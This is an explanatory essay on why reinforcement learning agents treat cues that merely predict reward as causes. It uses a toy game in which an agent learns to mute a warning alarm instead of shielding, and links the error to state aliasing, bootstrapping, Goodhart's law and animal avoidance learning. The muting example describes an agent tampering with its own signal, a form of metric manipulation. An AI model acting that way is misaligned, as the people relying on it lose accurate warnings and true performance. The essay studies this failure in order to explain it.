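# Why reinforcement learning agents mistake predictive cues for causes of reward: the warning-sound example

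## What is the mistake in the warning-sound example?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through reward and penalty. The program tries actions, gains or loses points, and gradually learns to repeat the actions that have gained the most. Suppose someone trains such a program on a video game in which a warning sound plays shortly before an enemy attack takes points away. Over many rounds, the sound and the loss repeatedly occur together. It would be useful for the program to learn to take cover when it hears the sound. But it may instead learn to press a button that mutes the alarm, as if the sound caused the loss, even though the attack still takes away the same points.

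The sound is a cue, meaning something the program observes that predicts a reward or penalty, whether or not it causes it. The mistake is to treat a cue that only predicts the loss as though it caused the loss. The story is an illustration, not a record of a training run. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about the same error using other examples, often a barometer.

### The terms and the game

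The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything outside it, which here means the game, including its alarm and mute button. At each step the agent receives an observation (what it perceives at that moment) and picks an action. The hidden state is the set of facts about the game that the agent does not perceive, such as an attack already on its way. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) likewise splits the state of an environment into an observation signal and a latent part.

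A reward is a single number the agent receives after an action, and a penalty is a negative reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. The agent tries to maximize what Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the "return". In the simplest case, which the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out, the return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment to the end of the round. The value of a situation, or of an action taken in it, is the return that the agent expects from there. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, stresses that a situation can bring little immediate reward and still have a high value because of what usually follows. Conversely, hearing the alarm brings no penalty, but its value is low because a penalty tends to follow.

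The running example is a small game in which each round has two steps. In 20% of rounds, an attack is on its way from the start, and the alarm sounds in those rounds and no others. At step 1, the agent observes the step number and whether the alarm is sounding, but not the attack itself. It can then wait, mute the alarm, or raise a shield. Muting makes the next observation "quiet", and a raised shield shows on the screen from then on. The agent loses 3 points for raising the shield and none for waiting or muting. All three actions are also available in quiet rounds, though muting changes nothing there. At step 2, the agent gets a new observation but has no further choice. The round then ends, and the agent loses 10 points if there was an attack and no shield.

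Four policies are worth comparing.

| Policy | Loss in an attack round (20%) | Loss in a round without attack (80%) | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mute the alarm | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Always raise the shield | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Raise the shield on hearing the alarm | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Raising the shield in every round loses 3 points per round, while doing nothing loses only 2 on average. An agent without an alarm should therefore never shield. An agent that hears the alarm and acts on it loses only 0.6 points per round on average, an improvement of 1.4. Experiments with richer games also find that sound can help. In ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom, *Do Autonomous Agents Benefit from Hearing?* (2019) reports that agents given both audio and the picture earned a better average reward and took fewer steps than agents given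 the picture alone.

The observation "step 2, quiet, no shield" occurs both in a safe round in which the agent waited and in an attack round in which it pressed mute. The safe round ends with no loss and the attack round with a loss of 10, but the screen looks the same in both at this step. The correct prediction from this observation therefore depends on the agent's previous action. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) construct a five-state example with the same structure, in which the agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical but have different endings.

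### Cue, cause and common cause

When the agent takes no action, the alarm predicts the damage perfectly and comes before it. Because causes precede their effects, this order rules out the damage setting off the alarm, but not the alarm causing the damage. An agent that knew only that the alarm comes before the damage would have no reason to prefer the true explanation.

The game's program schedules an attack at the start of the round, and this causes both the sound and, separately, the damage. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized such cases into a principle in a book published posthumously in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2012) describes it, if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B), and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause.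 Once that cause is taken into account, the two events are independent.

For an agent that ignores the alarm, the alarm and damage each have probability 0.2. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 4% of rounds, but they coincide in 20%. For someone who already knows whether an attack is coming, the alarm adds nothing to the prediction of damage. These probabilities fit the common cause principle. Whether the principle always holds is disputed, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that it does not appear to be universally valid. The dispute doesn't affect this example, because the game's rules specify the common cause.

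Schulte and Poupart use "confounder" only for an unobserved common cause, and the coming attack is one for the agent, which cannot observe it. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but staying away from the doctor does not make anyone healthier.

The risk of attack in a quiet round depends on why the round is quiet. If nobody has touched the alarm, a quiet round carries no risk, but if somebody disconnects the alarm in every round, every round is quiet and 20% of them still bring an attack. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing from doing, and writes P(y | x) for the probability of y on seeing x and P(y | do(x)) for its probability on bringing x about. Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define causes as regularities. A falling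 barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, and Papineau (1978), in setting out the problem, adds the proviso that the barometer "hasn't been fiddled with". An agent that can mute the alarm can interfere with its own warning signal in the same way.

### What counts as the mistake

The mistake is this: acting to change the cue in order to change the outcome, when the cue has no effect on the outcome.

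The phrase "in order to" needs some care, since a program may not have intentions. For a simple agent like the one in the game, the phrase applies if the agent presses the mute button because it assigns a high value to muting, and it assigns that value because muting leads to a quiet screen. An agent that tries the button once at random, to find out what it does, has not made the mistake. Muting would not be a mistake either if the game took off a point for the noise itself, because the sound would then cause part of the loss.

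Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, comes very close to this definition, describing agents that try to influence variables that are correlated with their goal but do not reliably cause it. In Ashton's example, a dog in Scotland wants a walk. The dog can see a barometer but not the air pressure, which determines both the reading and, with some randomness, the weather to come. A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points, a walk in the rain with a coat earns 4, and the wrong choice of clothing loses 8. The barometer also has a button that sets its reading to high.

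The pressure corresponds closely to the coming attack in the warning-sound game, the reading to the alarm, and the coat to the shield. In the version where a fresh coin toss determines the pressure at each step, Ashton's probabilities imply that sun follows a high reading 82% of the time when the button has not been pressed. Pressing the button also produces a high reading, but the chance of sun is then 50%. The main difference from the game is that the dog can also gain by waiting, because the pressure may change, whereas waiting does not stop a coming attack.

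Ashton's title refers to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures it covers into four groups, one of which they call causal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this group as cases where the measure and the goal have a non-causal relationship, and intervening on one may fail to affect the other. Muting the alarm belongs to a type within this group that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone sets the measure directly and affects nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. The pupils have learned no more than before, and the grades no longer show what they have learned.

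Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish intervening from selecting, which helps locate the mistake. Suppose the agent could decline a round after hearing its first second. Declining every round with an alarm would be an excellent policy, because the remaining rounds are safe. The agent would be using the cue to choose among rounds, without changing the link between the cue and the attack. It goes wrong only when it accepts a dangerous round and makes it sound like a safe one.

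Of the things that can be confused with this mistake, the most common is probably giving the cue a low value, or, loosely speaking, disliking it. Even under the best policy in the table, the alarm means a loss of 3 points, compared with 0 in a quiet round, so an agent that values the alarm at −3 is correct. *Did You Hear That?* (2019) concerns agents that learn to play video games from sounds alone. In its simplest design, the agent stores one weight for each type of sound and learns from wins and losses that some sounds are desirable and others are not. These weights summarize the evidence well, and they become a problem only if the agent goes on to produce or suppress the sounds for their own sake.

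Relying on a cue that later stops predicting is also different from the mistake in the warning-sound example. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score in the video game Pong, but moved the wrong way and missed the ball when the researchers hid the opponent from the screen. The agent had evidently come to depend on seeing the opponent, but it never tried to steer the ball by moving the opponent. Similarly, Volodin and colleagues describe a listener who predicts the sunrise from a rooster's crow and then moves to a place without roosters, where the sun still rises. The listener's method of prediction is fragile. Someone who silenced the rooster to delay the sunrise would be making the mistake in the warning-sound example, even if the crow had always been a reliable predictor.

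Leaving a dangerous place is the hardest case to distinguish from the mistake, because it can look like fleeing a noise. If an alarm sounds only in a room that is about to come under fire, an agent that walks out escapes both the sound and the danger. Leaving is a good action because the agent is safer in its new position, whether or not the sound stops. But an observer who saw only the agent leaving could not tell whether it had learned about the danger or just the noise, since either could lead it to leave. Adding a mute button to the room would separate the two cases, because pressing it would stop the noise but not the danger.

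### When the mistake costs something

If the agent cannot affect the sound, the mistake is harmless. The agent may be quite wrong about what causes the damage, but without a mute button it has no way to act on that error. Ashton asks whether the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in chess, Go and a range of computer games, were possible because those problems have straightforward causal dependencies. If so, good results in such games would be weak evidence of how well the same methods work where an agent can tamper with its own instruments.

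Even with a mute button, the mistake reduces the agent's reward only when muting replaces a better action. Without the shield, muting and waiting both lose 2.0 points per round on average, and no policy can do better. The same is true if using the shield loses more than 10 points, since even an agent that knew of every attack would then prefer to take the hit. If using the shield loses 3 points, an agent that mutes instead loses 7 more points than it needs to in every attack round, or 1.4 per round on average.

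This error does not show in the score, because an agent that mutes the alarm and an agent that ignores it both lose 2.0 points on average. A small penalty of 1 point per button press would raise the muting agent's average loss to 2.2, while the other agent's would stay at 2.0.

Mistaking a cue for a cause can do much more harm outside games. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C but was correlated with eating rotten meat. It reports that mistaking this correlation for causation seriously harmed Scott's Antarctic expedition. Throwing out the rotten meat removes the cue but does not correct the deficiency.

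Muting can also cause harm that the small game leaves out. If the shield could still be raised at step 2, an agent that had only waited would hear the alarm again and get a second chance. If the agent had pressed mute instead, it would hear no alarm and, unless it remembered pressing the button, couldn't tell the round from a safe one.

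## How does learning from reward make silencing the sound look worthwhile?

An agent can learn to press the mute button without any false belief about what causes the damage. The simplest agents keep only a table of values, with one entry for each observation or for each action in each observation, and update it after every step. Whether muting gets a higher value than using the shield depends on how they update the table and which situations they can tell apart.

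### How the alarm acquires its value

The oldest of the relevant rules comes from psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of classical conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that one stimulus (a tone, say) predicts another (food, or a shock). As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the model predicts an outcome and uses the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome to correct its estimates. For each cue present on a trial, the correction is:

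change in V = α × β × (outcome − total V)

V is the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome, and total V is the sum of these strengths over all the cues present. The factor α reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.

For simplicity, we count the game's outcome in points and merge α and β into one learning rate of 0.1. If the agent does nothing when it hears the alarm, the first attack moves the alarm's V from 0 to −1, because 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1. The second takes it to −1.9 and the third to −2.71. After 20 attacks it is about −8.8, and it keeps moving in smaller and smaller steps toward −10, which is the right forecast for an agent that never takes cover.

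The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce the mistake on its own. It treats a whole round as one trial and has no term for actions, so it can't rank muting or shielding. Under the rule, a cue also gains strength only from the trial's outcome, although animals can learn about a cue that merely comes before another, familiar cue.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, lets value pass from one cue to another. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the value of what it observes next:

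new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

Here α is the learning rate. The agent uses V(next), which is an estimate, in place of the return that actually follows, and this is called bootstrapping. Many versions of the rule also discount later rewards, meaning they count for less, but the game has only two steps and doesn't need this.

If the agent doesn't silence the alarm, it hears the sound at both steps of an attack round. In the first such round, the loss at the end moves the value of "step 2, alarm" from 0 to −1. The value of "step 1, alarm" stays at 0, because the agent updated it before the loss arrived. In the second attack round, "step 1, alarm" moves to −0.1 and "step 2, alarm" to −1.9. Eventually both reach −10. The effect of the loss spreads back to the earliest cue that predicts it, which helps in long games, where an agent often has to act many steps before it loses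 any points.

To choose between actions, the agent needs a value for each action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(o, a) for taking action a after observation o, and updates it in the same way:

new Q(o, a) = Q(o, a) + α × [reward + highest Q at the next observation − Q(o, a)]

The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally it explores by trying another at random. It has no choice to make at step 2 of the game, so the "highest Q" there is just the value of the step-2 observation.

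Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the best action whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, uses the Q of the action the agent takes next. This game offers no choice at step 2, so the two methods make identical updates and on-policy learning gives no protection. In Ashton's dog-and-barometer experiment, however, an off-policy program pressed the button in all ten runs and an on-policy program in none.

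### Why the quiet screen looks safe

Suppose that the agent is still exploring and mutes 10% of alarms, and that it leaves the shield down in quiet rounds. At step 2 it then observes "quiet, no shield" in 82% of all rounds. Safe rounds make up 80 of those percentage points, and attack rounds with a muted alarm make up the other 2. All of them update the same entry in the table, which settles at the average:

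−10 × 0.02 / 0.82 = −0.24

Muting costs no points and leads to this observation, so the learned value of muting an alarm is also −0.24.

| On hearing the alarm | Learned value when the agent mutes 10% of alarms | Learned value when it mutes every alarm | Return that actually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Mute | −0.24 | −2 | −10 |
| Raise the shield | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Only the learned values for muting are wrong. When the agent presses the button, it moves from an observation valued at −10 to one valued at −0.24. The update counts this as a gain of almost 10 points, even though the score has not changed. Psychologists proposed something similar for animals in two-factor theory, in which ending a feared signal is itself rewarding.

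Because −0.24 is better than −3, the agent starts to mute more often, which gradually makes a quiet screen a less reliable sign of safety. If it mutes a share m of alarms, the value of "quiet, no shield" is −10 × 0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m), which simplifies to −10m / (4 + m). Once it mutes every alarm, every round is quiet at step 2 and 20% of rounds end in damage, so the value is −2. This is still better than −3, so the agent keeps muting however long it trains. It loses 2.0 points per round on average, when it could have lost only 0.6.

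This error is hard to see in the table. An agent that mutes every alarm predicts a return of −2 in every round, and its average return is −2. Its prediction is 8 points too high in the 20% of rounds with an attack and 2 points too low in the other 80%. These errors cancel, so comparing predicted and actual scores averaged over many rounds would not reveal them.

Starting from the right policy does not help either. An agent that shields on every alarm and only occasionally tries muting learns that the quiet screen is worth almost 0, so muting seems to work very well. In *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, Pendrith and McGarity (1997) call a policy a "learning equilibrium" if it stays the same when the agent follows it and updates its values. They prove that, under one-step Q-learning, the best policy available to an agent without memory need not be a learning equilibrium.

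The proof uses a two-move game in which the reward depends on both moves. Playing 0 then 0 earns 1 point, 0 then 1 loses 2, 1 then 0 earns nothing, and 1 then 1 earns 2. The agent sees the same second screen whatever its first move was, so one-step Q-learning gives both first moves the same value and the agent ends up choosing them about equally often. With that split, a second move of 0 earns 0.5 points on average and a second move of 1 earns 0, so the agent abandons the best policy (1 then 1) even if it starts there.

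Whether an agent keeps muting the alarm depends on how many points it loses by using the shield. If attacks occur with probability p and do damage D, an agent that mutes every alarm values muting at −pD, as if the game had no alarm. It therefore continues to prefer muting if using the shield loses more than pD points, but muting is an error that loses points if the shield would lose fewer than D. In the warning-sound game, both conditions hold when using the shield loses between 2 and 10 points.

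### What memory changes

The calculation needs both state aliasing and bootstrapping. State aliasing means that two situations with different futures look the same to the agent and so share one value, as the muted attack round and the safe round do at step 2. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates the resulting error with two labelled doors, one leading to a room with a treasure and the other to a room with a tiger. Both rooms are completely dark. An agent that goes only by its latest observation gives darkness a single value, and bootstrapping passes this value back to both doors, even though the agent can tell the doors apart.

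*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, works out what the one-step rules converge to when different states look the same to the agent, which is called aliasing. The value of an observation becomes an average over the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often each occurs under the policy the agent follows while learning. With full observation, Q-learning converges to the same values whatever the agent does during training, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Aliasing removes that guarantee, which is why the value of the quiet screen moves from −0.24 to −2 as the agent's behavior changes, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

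The aliasing disappears if the agent stores its previous observation alongside the current one and otherwise learns exactly as before. "Quiet after alarm" now has its own entry in the table, and its value goes to −10 because it arises only when the agent has muted a real warning. "Quiet after quiet" goes to 0. Muting an alarm is then worth −10, the same as waiting, while using the shield is worth −3. The agent therefore learns the best policy, which loses 0.6 points per round, without learning anything about causes.

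How much memory is enough? Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a precise answer for partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, the standard model of a decision problem in which the agent perceives only part of the state. They use "agent state" for whatever the agent retains and bases its action on. If it meets two conditions, the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest:

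- The agent state and the action predict the expected reward as well as the full history does.
- The agent state and the action predict the next agent state as well as the full history does.

The latest observation alone fails the first condition, because after "step 2, quiet, no shield" the expected reward is −10 if the history contains an alarm and 0 if it does not. The last two observations together meet both conditions. Practitioners often provide this kind of short memory through frame stacking, which means giving the program several recent frames of the game at once.

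Remembering only its last action helps the agent less. It can tell "quiet after waiting" (worth 0) from "quiet after muting", but not whether there was an alarm to mute. As long as it presses the mute button equally often in both kinds of round, "quiet after muting" is worth −2, and muting an alarm looks better than the shield. The agent then mutes alarms far more often than it presses the button in quiet rounds, so the value falls towards −10 and the shield looks better. After that, it mutes only when it explores at random, which happens equally often in both kinds of round, so the value climbs back to −2 and the cycle repeats.

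Remembering one previous observation was enough in the two-step game only because the damage came so soon after the muting. If another quiet step comes between them, with no further chance to shield, the last two observations at the final step are "quiet, quiet" in both kinds of round. If the agent mutes every alarm, "quiet, quiet" has a value of −2 in both, and bootstrapping carries that −2 back through "quiet after alarm" to the mute button.

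An agent could ignore all this and treat each observation as if it were the full state, an approach that *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) calls "natural, though optimistic". An earlier proof cited in that paper shows that Q-learning on the latest observation converges under mild conditions, one of which is that the agent explores at random throughout. The proof guarantees that the learned values settle, but not that they are correct. In the game, an agent that always picks its action at random would settle on a value of about −1.1 for muting an alarm, and muting would still look better than the shield.

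### What full returns change

The agent can also keep its poor memory and stop bootstrapping, as in Monte Carlo learning. It waits until the round is over, adds up the points that followed each action, and averages these sums. Muting an alarm is always followed by a loss of 10, so its average is −10 and the agent chooses the shield.

The quiet screen at step 2 is as ambiguous as before, and its value is still an average over safe and dangerous rounds, but the agent no longer uses that value to judge the mute button. Singh and colleagues describe an example that isolates this difference. Two observations both lead, with no immediate payoff, to the same third observation, but only one leads reliably to a payoff of 2 one step later. One-step temporal-difference learning gives the two the same value, while averaging over full returns gives them different values.

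Pendrith and McGarity also prove that if the agent learns from full returns without discounting, the best memoryless policy is always a learning equilibrium. The agent may still not find it, because a worse policy can be an equilibrium too. In their two-move game, an agent playing 0 then 0 earns 1 point and would do worse by changing either move alone, so it may never discover that changing both earns 2. The warning-sound game doesn't have this problem, because only the agent's choice when it hears the alarm really matters.

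Full returns vary with everything that happens later in a round, so in long games an agent may need many rounds to average out the noise. Many programs therefore mix full returns with bootstrapped targets, using a method called TD(λ), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent uses only bootstrapped targets, and at λ = 1 it uses only full returns. In the two-step game, λ is the weight on the full return.

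Agents usually implement the mixture with an eligibility trace, a temporary mark on each recent observation and action that fades by a factor of λ at every step. When a surprise occurs, the agent corrects every marked entry in proportion to its mark. Suppose the agent mutes every alarm, so that the quiet screen is worth −2. An attack now takes 10 points, which is 8 worse than predicted. The trace passes λ × (−8) of this surprise back to the mute button, and the value of muting settles at:

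−2 − 8λ

This falls below the shield's −3 once λ exceeds 0.125, so even a small weight on the full return makes habitual muting unattractive. But when muting is rare, the quiet screen is worth almost 0 and muting is worth about −10λ, which is still better than −3 if λ is below 0.3. Between 0.125 and 0.3, the agent switches back and forth between muting and the shield, because muting looks good while it is rare and bad once it is a habit. Above 0.3, the shield is better no matter how often the agent mutes.

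These thresholds depend on the shield's penalty and on the delay between muting and damage. For any λ below 1, the mistake survives if the shield's penalty is close enough to the damage it prevents. At λ = 0.9, habitual muting is worth −9.2, so it still looks better than a shield that loses 9.5 points, although the shield would save half a point in every attack. Pendrith and McGarity prove the general result with an estimate of the same form, λ times an action's own return plus (1 − λ) times a shared value. Delay weakens the trace, so if ten identical quiet steps separate the muting from the damage, habitual muting is worth −2 − 8λ¹⁰, and λ has to exceed about 0.81 before the three-point shield looks better.

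Eligibility traces have worked well in practice. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) tests Sarsa with eligibility traces on problems with hidden state, and *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* (1998) summarizes the result as showing that the method can find optimal memoryless policies efficiently. Success on those problems doesn't guarantee success on others. *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) constructs a small problem on which Sarsa with traces fails at every λ, including 1. The agent makes two moves in a row from screens that look identical, and alternating between the two actions pays more than repeating either. Whichever action the agent settles on, the other then looks better. The warning-sound game avoids this difficulty because it shows the step number, so the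 agent never sees the same observation twice in a round.

Comparing the values learned at two settings of λ can also reveal that the agent's memory is missing something. When the agent mutes 10% of alarms, muting is worth −0.24 at λ = 0 and −10 at λ = 1. If the observations told the agent everything relevant, the two values would be equal. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the difference is exactly zero in fully observed problems and almost always non-zero in a broad class of partially observed ones. In the exceptions, the errors happen to cancel, but in the paper's example of this, adding almost any random one-bit memory was enough to make the difference non-zero.

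They then trained agents to reduce this difference. Each agent had a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, and learned two value estimates with different λ, with a penalty when the two disagreed. On four games that need memory (Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a rock-collecting task), these agents did better than recurrent agents trained without the penalty and agents with no memory. In the larger rock-collecting task, the other agents soon learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. An agent can therefore detect from its own value estimates that it is confusing different situations, without being told the hidden state.

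### When the agent never settles

The mistake is stable only if raising the shield subtracts more than 2 points. If it subtracts 1 point instead and, for simplicity, the agent can raise it only while the alarm is sounding, the best policy loses only 0.2 points per round. Muting still looks better at first, with a value of −0.24 against −1 for raising the shield. As the agent mutes more, the value of the quiet screen falls, and it reaches −1 when 10m / (4 + m) = 1, or m = 4/9, so muting looks best only while the agent mutes fewer than about 44% of alarms.

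A one-step Q-learner that usually picks the action with the highest estimated value can't stay at that point. It mutes nearly every alarm until its estimated value for the quiet screen falls below −1, then switches to the shield. Almost all quiet screens now come from safe rounds, so the estimate rises and the agent goes back to muting. It keeps alternating between muting, which loses about 2.0 points per round, and using the shield, which loses about 0.2.

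Perkins proves that the same thing happens in an example with discounting. The agent chooses between a long route to a screen where it gains 1 point and a short route to an identical-looking screen where it loses 1. When it mostly takes the long route, it learns to expect a gain at the screen, so the short route seems better because it gets there sooner. When it mostly takes the short route, it learns to expect a loss there, so the long route seems better because it delays the loss. Learning from full returns would quickly show which route is better.

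*A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, by Perkins and Precup, attributes such cycles to abrupt changes in the agent's choices. When two values are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can reverse what the agent does. That changes how often it meets each hidden state, which changes the values again. If the agent instead shifts its choices gradually as the values change, there is a point at which both can settle. In the game with the one-point shield, this point could be close to the balance at which the agent mutes 44% of alarms. The agent would then lose about 1.0 point per round, five times as much as necessary. Gradual choice can therefore stop the cycling without correcting the value of the quiet screen.

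The agent may also go wrong in another way if it can raise the one-point shield in quiet rounds too. Once it values the quiet screen at less than −1, raising the shield looks better than leaving it down, even in a round with no alarm. Suppose the agent now shields in every round except when it experiments with the other two actions, which it tries equally often. One in nine of the unshielded quiet screens it still sees comes from an attack round, so their value is −1.1 and the shield still looks better. Outside these experiments, the agent keeps losing 1 point every round, although it has no reason to shield in 80% of rounds.

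It is not obvious how much to worry about such cases in general. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with Sutton and Barto's textbook, reports that Q-learning copes well when observations fall only slightly short of the full state, though it can oscillate in simple environments. Singh and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that performance can't be expected to degrade gracefully in general because confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Both can be right, because the number of states an agent confuses is a poor guide to how much it stands to lose. The warning-sound game contains a single confused pair, and multiplying all its penalties by 100 would multiply the loss from the mistake by 100.

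### Does learning by association always produce the mistake?

A Q-learner that remembers one previous observation and keeps trying all three actions learns to raise the shield. It has no causal model, only a larger table of what tends to follow what, but association is enough to learn that muting tends to precede a loss of 10. The calculation therefore does not show that every agent that learns by association will eventually treat the alarm as the cause of the damage.

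The mistake is stable in this game only if several conditions hold at once. The agent must be able to change the cue, and the changed cue must look like a safe round to an agent with its memory. The agent must also judge muting mostly by the value of the next screen, with a weight of less than 0.125 on the full return. The shield must deduct between 2 and 10 points. Changing any one of these conditions removes the mistake, makes it harmless or makes it less stable.

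More exploration does not help an agent without memory, because it discovers the misleading value of muting only by trying the button. An agent with enough memory, however, needs exploration to find the shield. If all its values start at −20 and it always takes the action that looks best, it may wait when it first hears an alarm. The value of waiting then rises towards −10 while the values of muting and raising the shield stay at −20, so the agent never raises the shield. It fails without overvaluing muting, because it has never learned anything about the button.

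It is also easier to give an agent "enough memory" in a two-step game than in other settings. Sinha and Mahajan note that a fixed window of past observations and actions does not in general satisfy their two conditions. If the attack came several minutes after the alarm, an agent that stored only the last few frames could not tell an attack round with a muted alarm from a safe round while it waited.

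## What do animals and people do with a warning signal?

By the 1940s psychologists were studying a version of this problem in animals. In a typical experiment on signalled avoidance, a rat hears a tone and receives an electric shock a few seconds later unless it responds in time, for example by running to the other half of its box. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) note in *Avoidance learning* that this response typically also switches off the warning. Running therefore prevents the shock, like the shield in the warning-sound game, and ends the tone, like the mute button. As long as one response does both, the rat's behavior looks the same whether it is running to end the tone or to prevent the shock.

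### When does a cue become a warning?

A rat has no reason to run until it has learned that the tone means trouble, and hearing the tone and getting a shock together is not enough to teach it this. If shocks come at the same rate whether or not the tone is playing, animals do not freeze when they hear it, although some tones do come with shocks. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, credit Rescorla with the conclusion that conditioning depends on contingency, which is how far the cue changes the likelihood of the outcome. A common measure of contingency is:

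ΔP = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

In the warning-sound game, ΔP for the alarm is 1 − 0 = 1 if the agent uses neither the mute button nor the shield. Suppose instead that attacks came in 20% of rounds regardless of the alarm. Alarms and attacks would still coincide sometimes, but ΔP would be 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A temporal-difference learner that never used the shield would assign a value of −2 to both the alarm and the quiet screen, so muting would not increase its predicted reward.

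Qian and colleagues tested how well ΔP predicts behavior, using thirsty mice and water instead of shocks. An odor came before a drop of water 75% of the time, and the mice learned to start licking when they smelled it. For one group, the researchers then added unannounced water in trials without any odor. This raised the chance of water without the original odor to 50% and cut ΔP from 0.75 to 0.25. These mice licked less at the odor, even though water still followed it 75% of the time. Another group got the same extra water, but a new odor announced it. ΔP was again 0.25, yet these mice licked at the original odor as much as before.

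ΔP therefore can't be the whole explanation. Temporal-difference learning does better because it compares the value of the odor with the value of the wait before it. Unannounced water raises the value of the wait, so the odor adds less. But a model that kept perfect time between trials wrongly predicted a drop in both groups, and Qian and colleagues could reproduce the mice's behavior only with a more suitable representation of the waiting period.

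Contingency rules out coincidences, but it does not separate causes from mere predictors such as the alarm.

### Ending the warning or preventing the shock

When a rat responds to the tone in time, no shock follows, and early learning theorists struggled to explain how the absence of a shock could reward an animal. In his two-factor theory (1947), Orval Mowrer proposed that the rat first learns to fear the tone because shocks follow it. It then learns to run because running takes it away from the tone, or switches it off, and its fear drops. Krypotos and colleagues report that Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a mere by-product. On this theory, a rat that avoids a shock resembles the one-step learner that pressed mute, since both respond to the improvement that comes when the warning stops. The rat avoids the shock only because its box has no way to escape or stop the tone without also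 preventing the shock.

In the 1950s Leon Kamin trained four groups of rats to separate the effect of ending a warning signal from the effect of preventing the shock that followed it. The rats' response did both in the first group, only ended the signal in the second, only prevented the shock in the third, and did neither in the fourth. According to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Psy 342 Learning & Memory*, a set of course notes, only the first group showed much avoidance, and rats that could prevent the shock but not end the signal did poorly. In a further experiment, the signal stopped immediately after the response for some rats and up to 10 seconds later for others. Rats avoided the shock on more than 80% of trials with no delay, but on fewer than 10% with a 10-second delay.

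Both results suggest that ending the warning matters a great deal. But the rats that could end the signal without preventing the shock had something like a mute button, and they did not learn to use it much. One likely reason is that the shock came soon after the response, so an animal that remembered what it had just done could connect the response with the shock. The agent in the game makes a similar connection when it learns from full returns.

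The game also suggests why preventing the shock was not enough by itself. If a raised shield did not show on the screen and the alarm kept sounding, a one-step learner would reach the same observation, "step 2, alarm", whether it had raised the shield or waited. Both actions would lead to the same next value, so the shield would look exactly 3 points worse because of its penalty, and the agent would never learn to protect itself. The cause would be state aliasing, which also makes the useless mute button look good.

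If this is right, an animal may not need the warning to end if something else shows that its response worked. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which animals readily learned to avoid a shock even though the warning continued after they responded. One explanation is that other changes, such as new surroundings or the feel of the movement itself, had become safety signals, which are cues that predict no shock.

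People will work for such cues too. In an experiment reported in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, 72 participants learned to press the space bar to avoid an unpleasant outcome, and an aqua square appeared whenever they succeeded. They then saw two new striped patterns, neither of which was ever followed by the unpleasant outcome. They pressed more during the pattern where pressing still produced the square than during the one where it produced nothing.

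The square had only ever signaled that the danger was over, so this looks a little like mistaking a sign of safety for its cause. But the participants could not be sure that the new patterns were harmless. A cautious person might press the bar in case it was needed, and reasonably take the square as confirmation that pressing had worked.

### Why avoidance can outlast fear

Animals often keep avoiding a danger after they stop being afraid, although two-factor theory predicts that they will stop. In a well-known experiment by Richard Solomon and colleagues, dogs learned to jump a barrier to avoid a shock when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then played the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, which normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched off the shock device for good.

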